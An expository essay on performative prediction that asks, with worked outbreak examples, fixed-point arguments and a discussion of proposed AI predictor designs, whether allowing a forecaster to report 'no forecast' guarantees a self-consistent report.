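# Whether Adding "No Forecast" as a Possible Report Guarantees a Self-Consistent Prediction

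## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and the proposal to allow "no forecast"

A performative forecast is one that affects the event it is about. A prediction that a road will be clear can draw enough drivers to congest it, and a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so alter the outcome. Later work showed that in many cases a forecaster can find a number that accounts for the audience's reaction and still comes true.

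In other cases no such number exists. One possible fix is to let the forecaster decline to forecast and to count "no forecast" as a possible report. The question is whether there is then always some report that remains right after the audience has heard it.

### The response function

Suppose a health agency announces the probability of a large outbreak this winter. If the number is high, people keep their distance from one another, and the outbreak becomes less likely than if the number were low and they carried on as usual. For each report m, the response function f gives the probability f(m) that the event happens once the forecaster has made that report.

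Suppose the probability of the outbreak falls linearly from 0.9 if the agency announces 0 to 0.3 if it announces 1, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the agency announces 0.9, it will be badly wrong, because f(0.9) = 0.36. If it announces 0.36 instead, people relax and the true probability rises to 0.684.

A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after the forecaster announces it. Such a number is a fixed point of f. Here p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. An agency that announces 56.25% causes just enough caution to make the probability 56.25%.

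This audience is contrarian: it makes the event less likely when told it is likely, and more likely when told it is unlikely. Other audiences do the opposite, and then there may be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run to readers with money in the bank. With their response function, each of the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 is correct if the newspaper publishes it. They treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty for such forecasts because readers can draw no useful conclusion from an announced probability if the true one can be far above or below it.

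Epidemic models often leave out human behaviour. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of 276 modelling studies of COVID-19 interventions, of which only 38% tried to include human behaviour, often through a single factor such as mobility. That figure covers behaviour in general, and the review does not measure how many studies allowed for people's reactions to the forecast itself.

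### Private and public predictions, and the theorem of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions from public ones. The people concerned never hear a private prediction, so it has no effect on them, but a public prediction reaches them and can change what they do.

The correct private prediction can differ from the correct public one. Suppose that if no agency published a forecast, people would take moderate precautions and the probability of an outbreak would be 0.7. Then 0.7 is the correct private prediction, but publishing it would change the probability to f(0.7) = 0.48. A public prediction of 0.5625 would be correct.

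Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about market prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections in the same year, both asked when a correct public prediction exists. An election forecast can change the result because voters may switch to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser. Both papers found that continuity is enough. In the notation used here, at least one self-consistent number exists if f is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning that a small change in the announced number never makes the resulting probability jump.

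For a single yes-or-no event, a drawing is enough to prove it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument roughly as follows. The graph of f sits in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Self-consistent forecasts are the points where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph can start anywhere on the left edge, which is never below the diagonal, and end anywhere on the right edge, which is never above it. If f is continuous, meaning its graph can be drawn without lifting the pencil, the graph has to touch the diagonal somewhere.

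Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) is at least 0 because f(0) is at least 0, and g(1) is at most 0 because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, then so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. For that p, f(p) = p.

As long as the audience's reaction changes smoothly with the number, the proof holds whatever the audience's motives, even if they are contrarian.

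When there are more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities that sum to one, and the pencil argument no longer works. The possible lists for three outcomes form a triangle, those for four outcomes a tetrahedron, and so on. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule sending each point of such a shape to a point of the same shape leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is a self-consistent forecast.

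Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". Later papers have qualified this broad claim. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers established that a self-consistent forecast exists but left open how to find it efficiently. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the audience believes the forecast. In the outbreak example, if half the public ignores the agency and behaves as it would with no agency, and the outbreak's probability is the average of the values for the two halves, the response function becomes 0.8 − 0.3p. The self-consistent forecast then rises from 0.5625 to about 0.615.

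A correctprediction may also not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### An audience for which every number is wrong

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, strip the outbreak case down until no number works. Policymakers impose distancing if the announced probability of many infections is above 1/2, and otherwise they do nothing. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak always happens. The response function is then:

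- f(p) = 1 if p is at most 1/2;
- f(p) = 0 if p is above 1/2.

In the threshold example, no number the agency could announce is self-consistent. If it announces a number from 0 to 1/2, nobody distances and the outbreak is certain, so the correct number would have been 1. If it announces a number above 1/2, the policymakers act and the outbreak is impossible, so the correct number would have been 0.

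The gap between p and f(p) is at least 1/2 for every forecast p, and it equals 1/2 only when the agency announces 1/2. The policymakers respond to that announcement by doing nothing, so the outbreak is certain to follow, even though a forecast of 1/2 may sound like an admission of ignorance.

The 1954 theorem does not apply here, because f jumps at 1/2 from one side of the diagonal to the other. The rule is crude, since distancing does not always work and policymakers weigh more than one number. But an authority that must either close the schools or keep them open has to choose some threshold, so the jump is plausible.

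With the straight-line response function, the agency can approach a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly announcing whatever probability its last announcement produced. Starting from 0.9, it gets 0.36, then 0.684, then 0.4896, then about 0.606, and each round multiplies the distance to 0.5625 by 0.6. In the threshold example, the same procedure never settles. If the agency first announces 0.3, the outbreak becomes certain, so the agency corrects its forecast to 1. The policymakers then act and the outbreak becomes impossible, so the agency corrects its forecast to 0. Nobody acts on that forecast, so the outbreak is certain again, and the forecast keeps alternating between 1 and 0 forever.

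Smaller corrections do not help. If the agency moves only halfway towards the observed probability each time, it ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. When it announces 1/3, the observed probability is 1, so it moves up to 2/3, where the observed probability is 0 and it moves back down. Designers of machine-learning systems meet a similar problem when a deployed model changes the data it was built to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that after retraining on the new data, the designer soon needs to retrain again. Retraining does converge under suitable conditions, as in the straight-line case, but the threshold audience allows no self-consistent forecast for it to converge to.

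An audience can cause this even if it reacts differently to only one forecast, as in another of Boeken and colleagues' examples. Suppose the event has probability 0.2 if the forecaster announces exactly 0.9, and probability 0.9 after any other announcement. Announcing 0.9 is then wrong because the probability becomes 0.2, and announcing any other number is wrong because the probability is 0.9. Researchers sometimes call a situation in which the forecaster cannot be right the prophet's dilemma.

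### Adding abstention to the possible reports

So far the forecaster has had to name a number. Many prediction systems can instead return a special symbol in place of an answer, and machine-learning researchers call these *reject-option* predictors. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), the possible outputs are the ordinary labels plus "reject". *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the usual way to score such a system, which uses its risk (the average error over the cases it accepted) and its coverage (the share of cases it accepted). Declining a case lowers coverage and adds nothing to the error.

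At least one current design for predictors whose forecasts affect the world also allows abstention. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that releases either a probability or the symbol "noprediction". A released probability p must still be the system's prediction after it accounts for the effect of releasing p, which is the condition f(p) = p. The paper notes that there may be several such values "or none at all", but it does not propose abstention as the solution when there are none. The system withholds a number when it predicts that releasing the number would raise the risk of harm by too much.

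Still, it is easy to see how someone with both pieces in hand might put them together. Write N for abstention, understood as the observable report "no forecast", and add it to the numbers from 0 to 1. The argument for the repair then goes:

1. In a case like the threshold example, every number fails: there is no p with f(p) = p.
2. The predictor may also abstain, so N is available as a further report.
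3. A predictor who abstains asserts no number, so no outcome can falsify the abstention.
4. Therefore the enlarged set of reports always contains a self-consistent one. Where some number works the predictor can announce it, and where none does the predictor can report N.

The argument is appealing. Step 1 is arithmetic, and step 2 is a design decision that engineers make routinely. Step 3 agrees with the scoring rule for selective prediction, which never counts a declined case as an error. It also fits ordinary usage, since nobody accuses an agency of a false forecast on a day when it gave none.

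In most reject-option systems, though, the forecast does not affect what is being predicted. A program that declines to say whether a photograph shows a cat does not change the photograph. But when the outbreak agency publishes "no forecast", newspapers report it, and policymakers still have to decide whether to impose distancing. Whatever they decide, the outbreak then has some probability, f(N), which is as much a fact about the world as f(0.7). We call f(N) the silence baseline and write it as s.

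The value s need not equal the correct private prediction, which was 0.7 in the earlier version of the story, because an abstention is public, while people are unaware of a private prediction. People who expect a weekly number and hear that there will be none this week may well behave differently from people who never expected one.

The forecaster also cannot work out s from the reactions to numbers. Two different groups of policymakers would fit the threshold example. One imposes distancing only if it receives a number above 1/2, and the other imposes it unless it receives a number of 1/2 or less. They respond identically to every number from 0 to 1, but when the agency abstains, the first group does nothing, so s = 1, while the second imposes distancing, so s = 0. The example doesn't specify which group it describes, and a less predictable group might put s anywhere in between.

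Researchers who formalise the problem treat silence as having its own effects. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, lets a predictor answer with a set of probabilities, and includes the audience's reaction to the empty set, which one may read as a refusal to answer. In a worked example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and the probability of success if the answer is the empty set is 0.4. Bengio and colleagues likewise compare the probability of harm if their system abstains with the probability if it releases its number. Their comparison assumes that withholding is the conservative choice and leads to inaction, and they say that cases where abstention itself carries risk need a separate analysis. An outbreak agency whose silence leads a government to do nothing could easily be such a case.

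The challenge to the four-step argument therefore concerns the move from step 3, which is about what the predictor has asserted, to step 4. Self-consistency, as defined for numbers, compares what the predictor announced with what then happened, so a forecast p is compared with f(p). When the predictor abstains, the outcome is s, and whether step 4 follows depends on what, if anything, s should be compared with.

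## What it could mean for an abstention to be self-consistent

The response function f maps the report N, "no forecast", to a probability, s. Since N is a message rather than a probability, f(N) cannot equal N.

N fails to be a fixed point for a different reason than a number does. In the threshold example, 0.3 fails because f(0.3) = 1, but a different audience could have made 0.3 come true, whereas no audience could make f(N) equal N. A function can have a fixed point only if its outputs are the same kind of thing as its inputs. This holds for f on the numbers from 0 to 1, but adding N to the possible reports adds an input that is never an output. The equation f(m) = m therefore has no meaning at N until someone defines one.

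Heitzig runs into the same obstacle with predictors that answer with a set of probabilities. The simplest test of such an answer is whether the set contains the resulting probability. For a set with one member, p, this means f(p) = p. The empty set, which can represent a refusal to answer, always fails because it has no members. It also fails Heitzig's stricter test, which requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when the audience adopts some part of it as its own view. Those probabilities include the audience's reaction to the empty set, which was 0.4 in the start-up example, so the set cannot be empty. Heitzig's method therefore uses the reaction to a refusal as the starting point for computing an answer, and never ends with a refusal.

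To go on calling an abstention self-consistent, one has to say what s should be compared with, or drop the comparison. There are at least four ways to do this, and the threshold example can test them once it has a value for s. Suppose that when the agency abstains, policymakers fall back on their own hospital figures, which lead them to do nothing in 70% of winters. Without distancing the outbreak always happens, so s = 0.7. An abstention might then be:

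- unfalsifiable, if it asserts nothing that the outcome could contradict;
- rule-stable, if the predictor abstains exactly when no number is self-consistent, and this reason still holds after it has abstained;
- decoded, if the audience infers some probability d from the silence, and f(N) = d;
- privately correct, if the predictor knows s and keeps it to itself.

### Unfalsifiable: asserting nothing

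A report, whether a number or an abstention, can be called self-consistent if every probability it contains is the one that results from making the report. For a number p, this means f(p) = p. An abstention contains no probability, so it meets the definition trivially, much as a person without children can truthfully say that all their children are doctors.

On this definition, step 4 of the argument for abstention does follow from the first three steps. But the audience's response doesn't affect whether an abstention passes. The abstention passes when s = 0.7, and it would also pass if s were 0 or 1. A press release on an unrelated subject would pass too. Abstention passes even when the agency could make a truthful forecast, such as 0.5625 with the straight-line response function, so an agency that abstained every week would never fail the test.

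Oesterheld and colleagues valued self-consistency because it lets readers rely on the number they get, and an abstention gives them no number. Heitzig objects to the simplest test for sets on similar grounds, because the answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" always passes it. The unfalsifiable reading makes step 3 true, but step 4 then shows only the obvious point that an agency can avoid a wrong forecast by not making one.

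### Rule-stable: a reason that survives being acted on

An abstention can carry information if the audience knows the predictor's rule for abstaining. Suppose the agency announces a self-consistent number if one exists and otherwise abstains. Anyone who knows this rule can infer from an abstention that no number would have been right. They can also check whether that reason for abstaining still holds after the agency has abstained.

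Philosophers have proposed a similar check for beliefs. Eder, in *Epistemic Paradise Lost*, holds that a person can rationally believe a proposition only if their evidence supports it "stably", meaning that the evidence would still support it after they came to believe it. For example, there is good evidence that some logical truths are so complicated that nobody believes them. But a person who came to believe of one of them "this is true, and nobody believes it" would make the second half false by believing the first.

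Abstaining can undermine the reason for abstaining in the same way. Suppose an agency abstains whenever it puts the probability of the outbreak at 0.5. When it abstains, policymakers turn to their hospital figures instead, and the probability rises to 0.7, so the agency no longer has its reason to abstain.

The reason "no number is self-consistent" is harder for an abstention to undermine. Checking it means comparing p with f(p) for every p from 0 to 1. None of those comparisons involves s, so abstaining cannot affect them if f is fixed in advance. In the threshold example, the outbreak has probability 0.7 after the agency abstains, and still no number would have been right. The same would hold if s were 0.2. Rule-stability is therefore automatic for a fixed f.

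But f may not be fixed in advance, because people's reaction to a report can depend on the rule they think the agency follows. Policymakers who expect a number might write a trigger into their emergency plan, so that any forecast above 1/2 automatically starts distancing, which gives the response function of the threshold example. If they expect no forecast, they have no trigger in place. A number that arrives anyway goes to a committee, which increases distancing gradually with the forecast, and f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

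Suppose the agency's rule is to abstain exactly when no number is self-consistent. If the policymakers expect a number, they install the trigger, no number is self-consistent, and the agency abstains. If they expect an abstention, they install no trigger, 0.5625 is self-consistent, and the agency announces it. So the agency does the opposite of whatever they confidently expect. The agency can't tell whether a self-consistent number exists until it knows what the policymakers expect, and if they understand its rule, what they expect depends on whether such a number exists.

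If the reactions are swapped, abstention becomes self-consistent too easily. Suppose policymakers who are used to weekly numbers respond to them gradually, while those who are used to silence treat any number above 1/2 as an alarm. An agency with a reputation for forecasting can then announce 0.5625 and be right. An agency with a reputation for silence abstains, because any number it announced would turn out wrong. In both cases the agency does what policymakers expect. The silent agency is correct that no number would come true, but that is because of its own reputation.

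When f is fixed, rule-stability supports step 1 because it shows that the claim "every number fails" stays true after the predictor abstains. It also gives the predictor a coherent policy, but it does not show that people who hear "no forecast" have an accurate idea of the risk.

### Decoded: what the audience takes silence to mean

People who hear "no forecast" may well draw a conclusion from it. If they infer a probability d, we can compare d with s, and the abstention is self-consistent if f(N) = d. Here, the abstention is self-consistent if people take it to mean 70%, but not if they take it to mean 50%, which underestimates the risk by 20 percentage points.

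An audience could learn the 0.7 figure from experience. If the agency had abstained in a hundred similar winters and an outbreak had followed in about seventy, anyone who had kept count would take the next abstention to mean a roughly 70% chance of an outbreak.

This meaning removes the mismatch of kinds, since d and f(N) are both probabilities. It also includes ordinary forecasts as a special case, because an audience that takes the agency at its word decodes the announcement p as p, and the condition is again f(p) = p.

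In the threshold example, though, it means that policymakers must treat a probability they have inferred differently from one they have read. If the agency announces 0.7, they impose distancing and the outbreak cannot happen. If the agency stays silent and they infer 0.7, the probability is 0.7. This is possible, because an emergency plan may respond to published figures and ignore an official's hunch. But policymakers who act on any probability they believe, whatever its source, would impose distancing after inferring 0.7, and s would be 0. They would respond to N exactly as they would to an announcement of d, and in this example no d satisfies f(d) = d.

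If the decoded condition held for every audience, it would establish step 4 in a useful sense, because abstaining would leave people with a correct estimate whenever no numerical forecast is self-consistent. But whether the condition holds depends on the audience, so the word "always" in step 4 needs an argument that is missing from the four steps.

### Privately correct: knowing the number and not saying it

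Suppose the agency works out that s = 0.7, keeps the figure private and publishes "no forecast". The figure is correct, but if the agency had published it, policymakers would have imposed distancing and made it wrong.

The slip is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, except that the agency also publicly abstains. To arrive at 0.7, the agency had to account for the effect of that abstention.

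In an old puzzle about self-defeating announcements, a teacher tells the class that there will be a surprise test next week, and a student argues that this is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the first published response, by D. J. O'Connor in 1948, sided with the student. O'Connor thought the teacher could have given a surprise test by keeping quiet about it, and compared the announcement to the sentence "I am not speaking now". The encyclopedia's entry disputes this because the students still don't know which day the test will fall on, so the announcement removes only part of the surprise. The outbreak forecast defeats itself completely, since announcing 0.7 brings the probability down to 0.

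Designers of AI systems have tried to build predictors that produce a number of this kind. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system whose answer is occasionally erased before anyone reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the erasures are meant to make the oracle compute the answer that best predicts the future, assuming nobody ever reads that answer. When people do read it, the assumption is false, and Heitzig objects that the answer may then describe the wrong world. The agency with the locked drawer actually withholds its number, so this objection does not apply to it.

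A second difficulty is that the slip in the drawer has to account for any forecast that others publish when the agency abstains. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, its answer will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Similarly, if a newspaper publishes its own forecast whenever the agency abstains, s is the probability of an outbreak given both the agency's silence and the newspaper's number.

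The agency may also be unable to work out s. Palacio-Vera models groups of people who each choose between two actions. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group of only trackers, a fully believed forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, because people coordinate on the published number. Without that number, the result depends on what they expect of one another, which an outsider may be unable to discover.

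Private correctness helps with step 2 at most. It gives a predictor that knows the probability, and knows that announcing the probability would change it, an honest reason to abstain. It does not support step 4, because the accurate number remains private and the report is still N.

### Which of these is an equilibrium?

In economics and game theory, an equilibrium is roughly a situation in which people act on their beliefs, the results confirm those beliefs, and nobody has a reason to act differently. Changing s from 0.7 to 0.2, with everything else fixed, is one way to see which kind of abstention fits this description. The abstention still asserts nothing. f is unchanged for the numbers, so every number still fails and the agency's reason for abstaining still holds. A well-informed agency writes 0.2 on its slip of paper and is right again. But an audience that reads silence as 70% is now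 badly wrong. After enough winters it would notice and change its reading, and it might then change its behaviour too, which would move s again.

Only the decoded condition can fail because of what the audience believes, so it is the only one relevant to whether those beliefs will last, and the word "equilibrium" fits it best.

A self-consistent abstention is not enough for a guarantee, because the predictor must also prefer to abstain. Even among numerical forecasts, a self-consistent one may not be the predictor's best choice. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters scored by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which honesty is the unique best policy as long as the forecast does not affect the event. They prove that for every such rule there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast earns a better score.

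The straight-line outbreak example is one of these cases. Suppose the agency receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the outbreak happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty for announcing p is then 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p². The self-consistent forecast, 0.5625, has an expected penalty of about 0.2461. The lowest expected penalty, about 0.2455, comes from announcing about 0.545. That forecast is slightly wrong, because announcing it produces a probability of about 0.573. It still has a lower penalty because a lower number makes people less careful, which makes the outcome a little easier to predict.

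In the threshold example, 1/2 has the lowest penalty of any number under the same formula, at 0.25. An abstention has no p to put into the formula, so whoever designs the scheme has to choose its penalty. The agency abstains if that penalty is below 0.25 and announces 1/2 if it is above 0.25. The value of s doesn't affect this choice, so an agency may abstain even though the public misinterprets the abstention, or announce 1/2 even though the public would have interpreted an abstention correctly.

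### "Noprediction" in a proposed AI system

Bengio and colleagues describe a system with a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, the surrounding code that decides what to release. The Predictor always produces a number, which only the Scaffold can withhold. They define the "deployed Predictor" as a function that assigns to each question either a number strictly between 0 and 1, stored to a fixed number of binary digits, or the symbol "noprediction". An extra digit records whether the system has abstained, which keeps abstentions formally separate from numbers.

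Their consistency condition for releasing the number q in answer to the question whether y will happen, given x, is

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q stands for the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ for what the system releases. The "do" marks an intervention, which means the Predictor works out what would follow if the system were made to release q, without treating q as evidence about earlier events. This is the condition q = f(q), with the Predictor's estimate of f in place of f. Bengio and colleagues state it only for numbers.

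If no number satisfies the condition, Bengio and colleagues say the Scaffold can release a number q that approximately minimises the residual, the gap between q and the Predictor's estimate of what releasing q would bring about. In the threshold example, 1/2 has the smallest gap, 0.5, and 0.51 has a gap of 0.51. Both numbers approximately minimise the gap, but announcing 1/2 makes the outbreak certain and announcing 0.51 prevents it, so the Scaffold still has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to make such choices by explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion they accept is to prefer the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm.

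Abstention enters through a separate check, the Guardrail, which compares the risk of releasing q with the risk of abstaining. Write h(q) and h(N) for the Predictor's estimates of the probability of some specified harm in the two cases. The comparison uses log-odds, where logit(h) is the natural logarithm of h/(1 − h), and the added risk is

Δ = max(0, logit h(q) − logit h(N)).

If Δ is at least as large as a chosen threshold α, the system outputs "noprediction" instead of q.

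If the harm is the outbreak itself, then h(N) = s = 0.7, and the log-odds of harm under silence are about 0.85. Releasing 1/2 would make the outbreak certain and the log-odds infinite, so Bengio and colleagues cap probabilities just short of 0 and 1. With a cap of 0.999, the log-odds after releasing 1/2 are about 6.9, so Δ is about 6.1 and the system abstains for any threshold α below that. Releasing 0.51 would prevent the outbreak, so Δ is 0 and the system publishes that number for any positive α. Because publishing is safer than silence, the system would give a 51% chance to an outbreak that, by its own calculation, will not happen.

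Conversely, the system can withhold a self-consistent forecast. Under the straight-line response function, 0.5625 is self-consistent. Suppose that an abstention frightens people enough to lower the probability of an outbreak to 0.3. The odds of an outbreak are then 3 to 7 if the system abstains and 9 to 7 if it publishes 0.5625. Publishing triples the odds, so Δ is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and with α = 1 the system abstains.

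So this system can depart from the rule of abstaining exactly when no number is self-consistent, either by publishing a number when none is or by abstaining when one is. Its abstentions come closest to being privately correct, because the Predictor can estimate what will happen if the system abstains, and the Scaffold uses such an estimate without releasing it. The design does not require the audience to infer the right probability from "noprediction".

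Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with answering every question with "noprediction". Constant abstention therefore has zero added risk by definition, even in the threshold example, where it leaves a 70% chance of an outbreak.

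## Why an extra report need not create a fixed point

If people react to each number as they did before, adding N to the list of possible reports does not make any more of the numbers self-consistent. Only N itself could newly qualify. The equation f(N) = N has no meaning, but the same test can be applied to N and the numbers by asking whether the forecaster would stick to a report after working out its effect.

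### The revision map

Suppose the agency considers a report m, works out how the audience would react to it, and then applies its reporting rule to what it has learned. Let T(m) be the resulting report. T is the revision map, and a report m is stable if T(m) = m. The outputs of T are reports, so T(N) = N is a meaningful condition. It means that the agency still abstains after considering abstention and working out what would follow.

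Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe stable machine-learning models in a similar way. After deploying a stable model, the designer finds no reason in the resulting data to replace it, though a different model might have produced different data and done better. They compare this to an echo chamber.

Whether N is stable depends on the rule. The table applies three rules to the threshold example, with s = 0.7.

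| Rule | T(0.3) | T(0.8) | T(N) | Stable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always update: report the probability that the last report produced | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | none |
| Last resort: abstain if no number is self-consistent | N | N | N | N |
| Withdraw if wrong: abstain if a number is off by more than 0.1, keep it otherwise, and after silence report the resulting probability | N | N | 0.7 | none |

If the agency always updates, T(m) = f(m) for every report m. T(N) is then the number s, so N is unstable for every possible audience. With the threshold audience, an agency that starts from N moves to 0.7 and then alternates endlessly between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use the threshold example to make the same point about retraining. Their map takes each prediction to the number with the lowest expected squared error on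 the outcomes that prediction produced. For a yes-or-no event, that number is the event's probability, so their map is the "always update" rule without N, and it has no fixed point in the threshold example.

The "last resort" rule makes N stable, since abstaining cannot make any number right. But the designer secures that stability by writing a rule that returns N whatever happens after abstaining.

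An agency could also reasonably withdraw a number that proves badly wrong and publish one again when it knows the probability. Under that rule, it never settles on a report. All three rows of the table have the same audience and the same list of possible reports, so enlarging the list cannot be the reason the middle row has a stable report.

Even when a stable report exists, the agency may not reach it by repeated revision. If f(p) = 1 − p and the agency always updates, then 1/2 is stable, but starting from 0.3, the agency alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

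### A report with no neighbours

When the only possible reports are numbers, any continuous revision map has a fixed point, by the same crossing argument that proved the 1954 theorem. Once N is also a possible report, a fixed point is no longer guaranteed.

The crossing argument works because the numbers from 0 to 1 form a single unbroken line. N is not on that line, and no sequence of numbers gets gradually closer to it, so it is an isolated point. Adding N therefore makes the set of reports disconnected, meaning that it is in separate pieces. Brouwer's theorem covers only shapes that are in one piece, so it does not apply to this set.

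A conclusion can still hold where a theorem does not apply, so it takes a counterexample to show that the guarantee fails. Here is one:

- T(p) = N for every number p;
- T(N) = 1/2.

No report is stable, because T sends every number to N and sends N to 1/2. T is still continuous, meaning that reports close enough to any report m have revisions close to T(m). To check this, suppose numbers have their usual distances from each other and N is at distance 1 from all of them. Any report less than 1 away from a number is also a number, so it has the same revision, N. The only report less than 1 away from N is N itself, so T is continuous there too.

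In one example, an agency's rule is to publish its best estimate of the chance of an outbreak if it can tell how the public will behave, and otherwise to publish no forecast. Whenever it publishes any number, the public becomes erratic, panicking one week and ignoring the same figure the next. The agency can't vouch for its forecast, so it withdraws it. Without a forecast, people return to their usual habits, and the agency can see that the chance of an outbreak is 1/2. Its rule now requires it to publish 1/2, which makes the public erratic again. The public in this example isn't trying to prove the agency wrong, although some audiences might.

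The threshold audience can produce the same map without being erratic. Suppose s = 1/2 and the agency follows the "withdraw if wrong" rule. Every number is off by at least 1/2, so the agency withdraws it. After a silence, the agency publishes 1/2.

Letting the agency report additional symbols, such as "ask again next week", would not guarantee a fixed point either. If a set of reports falls into two separate pieces, some continuous map from the set to itself has no fixed point. One such map sends every report in the first piece to a single report in the second, and every report in the second to a single report in the first.

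A continuous revision map T on the enlarged set takes either every number to a number or every number to N. If T took one number p to a number and another number q to N, the revised report would have to jump from the line to N somewhere between p and q, and T would not be continuous. If T takes every number to a number, one of them is stable by the crossing argument, and the agency did not need N. If T takes every number to N, no number is stable, and N is stable only if T(N) = N. Continuity does not constrain T(N), because N has no neighbours, so T(N) can be a number, in which case no report is stable.

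Most realistic rules are not continuous in this sense. For example, an agency that keeps some forecasts and withdraws others has a discontinuous revision map.

### The continuity dilemma

A richer set of reports, in which "no forecast" is not an isolated point, need not help, because the obstacle already appears in the audience's response function f, before the agency has chosen any rule.

If f is continuous on the numbers, then by the 1954 theorem a self-consistent number exists whether or not the agency can abstain.

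Suppose f is not continuous on the numbers, as in the threshold example. Let F be the audience's response on any larger set of reports that contains the numbers and keeps their usual distances, with F(p) = f(p) for each number p. If F were continuous, it would also be continuous on the numbers, where it equals f. But f is not continuous there, so F can't be continuous either, whatever the additional reports are and however the audience reacts to them.

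So continuity cannot be the condition under which adding "no forecast" creates a fixed point. If continuity holds on the numerical reports, a fixed point already exists among them. If it fails there, adding another report cannot restore it.

The crossing argument still fails if we change which numbers count as close. Suppose we treat the numbers up to 1/2 as one piece and those above 1/2 as another, with a gap between them. The threshold audience's reaction is then continuous, but the set of reports is disconnected, even before we add N, and the crossing argument needs a connected set.

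A discontinuous response function can still have a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani described their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, in a passage that Rochberg (1967) quotes at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*. For example, suppose a bank's depositors panic if the announced probability of a run is above 1/2, so that f(p) = 0.9 for p > 1/2 and f(p) = 0.1 otherwise. The function jumps at 1/2, but both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent forecasts.

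Any response function f that never decreases has a self-consistent number, however many jumps it has. Let u be the least upper bound of all the numbers p with f(p) at least p. At least one such number exists, since 0 qualifies. Each such p is at most u, so f(u) is at least f(p), which is at least p. This makes f(u) an upper bound for these numbers, so f(u) is at least u. Applying f to both sides shows that f(f(u)) is at least f(u), so f(u) is also one of these numbers and is at most u. Therefore f(u) = u.

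A fixed point can be lost when the graph jumps down from above the diagonal to below it, which is typical of an audience that acts against the forecast once it passes a threshold. In those cases, an agency that abstains needs some other reason to expect stability, based on how people react to silence or on how it has written its own rule.

### Hedged forecasts

Between a plain number and silence, an agency can publish a hedged forecast, such as "about 50%, but with little confidence", and it can make the hedge as strong as it likes. Suppose its possible reports are versions of 50% with a hedge x that runs from 0, a plain forecast, to 1, which is silence (N). The set of reports is now connected, and it includes reports arbitrarily close to N.

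In the example of the erratic public, the agency revises plain 50% to silence and silence to plain 50%, so T(0) = 1 and T(1) = 0. T(x) − x is therefore positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if T is continuous, some hedge between them is stable. If T(x) = 1 − x, for instance, the stable hedge is 1/2.

The agency may never settle on a report, though, and if it does, the report is a hedged forecast. Suppose the public is erratic when the hedge is below 1/2 and calm otherwise. The agency then revises every hedge below 1/2 to silence and every hedge of 1/2 or more to plain 50%, so no report is stable. Joining N to the numbers therefore makes a fixed point possible but does not guarantee one.

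The same happens if the agency can hedge any number. Its reports then form a triangle, with the plain numbers along one side and N at the opposite corner, where the choice of number no longer matters. Brouwer's theorem covers only continuous maps from the triangle to itself, and the threshold audience's response still jumps at a point on the side with the plain numbers.

Whether a hedged forecast comes true depends on how its audience treats the hedge. Suppose policymakers ignore a forecast with hedge h with probability h, behaving as they would after silence, and otherwise treat it as a plain number. The probability of an outbreak is then (1 − h)f(p) + hs. In the threshold example with s = 0.7, a forecast of 0.56 with a hedge of 0.8 comes true. Policymakers act on the number with probability 0.2, and then there is no outbreak. They ignore it with probability 0.8, and then the probability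 of an outbreak is 0.7. The overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

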